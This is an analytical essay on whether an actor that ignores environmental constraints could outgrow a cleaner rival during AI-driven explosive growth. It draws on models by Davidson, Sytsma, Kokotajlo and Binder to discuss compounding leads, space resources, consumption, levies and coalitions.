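Davidson's second route to dominance is to seize resources that nobody owns yet, above all the sunlight that misses Earth.

If each country claims space resources in proportion to its output, a country with 60% of world output gets 60% of the solar system. This makes its share permanent without increasing it. Davidson gives the example of a country that has reached 90% of world output through better technology. The others would eventually catch up once that country reached the limits of technology, but not if it had already claimed 90% of the solar system.

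The same thing could happen to the constrained actor whose k is 10% lower. If both actors have the same ceiling, the constrained actor ends up with half of their combined output after a short delay. If they divide the solar system when the unconstrained actor has grown tenfold, the constrained actor permanently gets 34%, and if they divide it when the unconstrained actor has grown 100-fold, it gets 8%. An agreement to divide space equally before growth accelerated would avoid this loss without equalising growth rates, if both sides kept to it.

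In a winner-takes-all contest, a country with 60% of world output might take more than 90% of the resources. Davidson doesn't settle whether space would work like this, but he thinks it plausible because the first to arrive may have an advantage. If it does, a lead of a few months, for example in leaving Earth, could secure almost the whole solar system. In an intermediate case, where an actor's claims grew with the square of its output, an output lead of 1.9 to 1 would secure 78% of the resources.

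A deadline can make a small penalty decisive even without a race into space. In an appendix, Davidson asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. He supposes it has a monopoly on the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, and has nine months before a rival catches up. If that capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. If protecting the environment made each doubling take 10% longer, the company would have only about $290 trillion when its monopoly ended.

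Davidson would bet against physical capital doubling that fast immediately after AI reaches human level, and estimates that doubling would take about a year. He later added that the scenario is more plausible if it starts after AI systems have rapidly improved their own software.

### When an early lead lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, models competition between two AI powers in which the follower can catch up or the leader can pull away. It tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Imitation and investment tend to close the gaps. But a lead can also grow, because wider use helps developers improve the AI, better AI gets more use, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

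When hardware isn't scarce, an early lead fades only if two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ

λx and λz are the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and use would change by themselves, and a negative rate means the gap closes. β measures how much wider use improves quality, and ρ measures how much better quality widens use. If both λ values are −0.2, each gap would halve in about three and a half years without the feedback. With the feedback, the lead grows if βρ exceeds the product of the λ values, 0.04, so β and ρ both slightly above 0.2 would be enough. If λx is positive, better AI directly speeds up the leader's research, and the lead grows whatever the other values are.

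In Sytsma's simulations, the leader has an outside advantage for 3 to 24 months, and then it fades. An environmental edge could last much longer. One way to model it is as a constant push on the hardware gap. If an actor grows Δg a year faster than its rival, and the rival's catch-up rate is c, the lead levels off at e^(Δg/c). Sytsma uses catch-up rates of roughly 0.1 to 0.37 for hardware. At those rates, a growth gap of 2 percentage points would produce a lead that levels off between 1.06:1 and 1.22:1. With the 34-point fossil fuel gap, the lead would level off between 2.5:1 and 30:1.

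This calculation ignores the feedback from income to hardware. It may also exaggerate how well a constrained actor catches up, because catching up partly involves copying others' methods, and the constrained actor refuses to copy the dirty ones. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a small growth gap will compound forever.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen parameter values. Early leads faded in only about a fifth of them. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62% of runs, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded. AI directly sped up its own improvement in 96% of the runs with leads that large.

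The percentages depend heavily on the values Sytsma allowed. The simulations drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs had self-improving AI from the start. Sytsma warns against reading the results as forecasts. In runs with a growing lead that stayed below 100 to 1, the lead averaged just 1.3 to 1 after 20 years.

When being ahead makes an actor grow faster, almost any initial advantage can keep growing. The advantage could come from ignoring environmental constraints, but it could also come from a slightly larger economy or AI that is a few months ahead. Differences in environmental care would decide the outcome only if the two sides were otherwise nearly equal.

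### Gradual progress and shrinking leads

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that an actor could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progress were gradual. He thinks that since the industrial revolution, a 30-year technological lead has probably been enough to take over the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead should shrink in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and a company might keep its ideas secret long enough to use one.

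*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws a key part of the earlier argument, which had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project is three years ahead when progress becomes ten times faster for everybody. Its rivals can now find three years' worth of ideas in under four months, so its lead shrinks to less than four months unless it also finds many more ideas of its own.

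Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, as when most discoveries are public, the gap in seconds shrinks. He still thinks the lead needed for a decisive advantage gets shorter as progress speeds up. He also thinks a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain such an advantage.

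An environmental edge can avoid the problem he found, because it keeps adding to the delay. The two actors in the earlier example start level, growing at 30% a year, ten times the usual 3%. By Kokotajlo's rule, a decisive lead at that point would be three years. After three years, the unconstrained actor is ten times its original size and growing 100 times as fast as usual, so the lead it needs has fallen to 3.6 months. The constrained actor, whose k is 10% lower, is then four months behind, slightly more than the lead required.

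By that rule, a 10% penalty is just enough to be decisive, even though the unconstrained actor has less than twice its rival's output. But the rule is about technology, and an actor can be four months behind in output while having equally good weapons. Having 1.9 times as many weapons would be a worrying advantage but might not win a war against a well-prepared defender.

### How much growth people consume

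The constrained actor also falls behind for reasons unrelated to the environment, such as people wanting to consume much of what their economy produces. Binder estimates that an automated economy would double about once a year if it reinvested everything, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. At those rates, the slower economy's size relative to the faster one would halve every two and a half years. If full reinvestment doubled output every 10.5 months, as in Binder's model with fossil fuels, each halving would take a little under two years.

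Doubling every 20 months means growing at 0.42 a year, slightly slower than the 0.45 Binder found for an economy that runs on solar power and batteries and reinvests everything. So consuming half of output slows growth about as much as giving up fossil fuels. If the two effects multiply, an actor that consumed half its output and gave up fossil fuels would grow at about 0.24 a year. After five years, a rival that did neither would lead by about 16 to 1, compared with 5.5 to 1 if the two differed only in their energy source.

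Consumption holds an economy back much less if it stays at a fixed amount. If people in a single-industry economy start by consuming half of net output and never increase that amount, consumption takes up an ever smaller share of output as the economy grows. The economy eventually has half the output of a rival that consumes nothing, and falls no further behind. Environmental costs are less likely to shrink as a share of output, because a larger industry needs more filters and more clean power.

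Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* also suggests that consumption matters little in the first few years of automation. Today's economy can't make machinery fast enough to benefit from saving more than about 70% of output. If new factories could start work immediately, reinvesting half of output instead of all of it would delay the first doubling of energy production only from 2.4 years to 2.6. The second doubling would come after 4.5 years instead of 3.8. At a saving rate of 30%, close to today's, the first doubling would take 3.8 years. Binder expects a geopolitical race to push saving rates very high.

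A constrained actor may also lose ground by starting late. Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. An actor that delayed automation by two years to make sure its AI was safe could therefore fall as far behind as it would in four years without fossil fuels.

### Can restraint survive competition?

Binder doubts that countries could hold back automation for long, because "someone would say yes." If one US state banned the robots, companies would build their factories in the next state. If the United States refused the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would have to stop every other country from developing or importing it, and the temptation to use it would never go away.

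Binder's examples involve refusing automation altogether, which slows growth much more than automating cleanly does. After five years, an economy that kept growing at 3% would be about a forty-fifth the size of his fossil fuel economy, while the solar economy would be more than a sixth of its size. The temptation to abandon clean production is weaker but arises in the same way, because each country gains by polluting while its rivals produce cleanly, and fears that they will do the same.

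#### Starting with more

A constrained actor that starts with most of the world's output has time to respond. An unconstrained rival whose annual growth rate is 34 percentage points higher needs six and a half years to catch up if it starts with 10% of the two actors' combined output, and thirteen and a half years if it starts with 1%.

The faster-growing rival might never catch up if clean energy improves in the meantime. Suppose fossil fuels keep their advantage for four of the rival's doublings, which would give the rival a lead of 3.3 to 1 from an equal start. A constrained actor that began with more than 77% of combined output would still be larger when the advantage ended. But it would have to use this time to develop better clean technology or to restrain its rival.

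#### Rules that everyone has to follow

Restraint is easier to keep up when it applies to competitors too. In the single-industry economy, a levy that took 43% of the output a fossil fuel economy would otherwise reinvest would slow its growth to the solar economy's rate. If clean production slowed growth by less, a smaller levy would be enough. The authority collecting the levy would have to be strong enough to make the polluter pay, and would need to start before the polluter became too powerful to tax.

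Countries that agree to limit pollution also have to be able to tell whether others are cheating. In *AI 2040*, a policy plan Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast, he and his co-authors propose that the United States and China be extremely open with each other about AI research, so that fear of falling behind doesn't push them into a race. Heavy industry should be easier to monitor than software, because power plants and mines are hard to hide. A pollution agreement could therefore work even if the two countries didn't trust each other with their AI research.

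#### A coalition against the polluter

An ordinary technological leader can offer its neighbours cheap goods and a share of its growth. If the leader is making Earth uninhabitable, its neighbours will eventually lose their home even if they share these benefits, so almost every other country has a reason to oppose it. Together, those countries would probably produce a large majority of world output.

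Countries that produce cleanly would need to act as one economy. Suppose clean production lowers k by 43% and growth accelerates as on Davidson's curve. A coalition with 70% of world output would then outgrow a polluter with 30%. If the coalition split into two equal blocs that didn't trade with each other, the polluter would outgrow both. The coalition would also have to reward members for staying, because a country might otherwise leave to buy cheap goods from the polluter while others paid to contain it.

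Sytsma tested two ways for a follower to respond once the leader's income was five times its own. One was to restrict the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. The other was to use technical standards and purchasing restrictions to limit how widely other countries adopted the leader's AI. This second response is closer to a trade rule against dirty goods.

| Response at medium strength | Extreme leads avoided when AI speeds up its own improvement | Extreme leads avoided otherwise |
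|---|---|---|
| Restrict chips, supply chains and infrastructure | 6% | 68% |
| Limit adoption in other countries | 0.6% | 15% |

The percentages cover only runs that would otherwise have ended with a lead of at least 100 to 1. They concern a lead in AI, but a coalition could use the same chips and supply chains to put pressure on a polluter. Against self-improving AI, the strongest version of the first response prevented an extreme lead in about 25% of runs if the follower acted early, and in 12% if it waited until the leader was five times ahead. A coalition protecting Earth may have to act even earlier, because an unconstrained rival on the same planet could threaten the planet's habitability when the rival was only two to four times as large.
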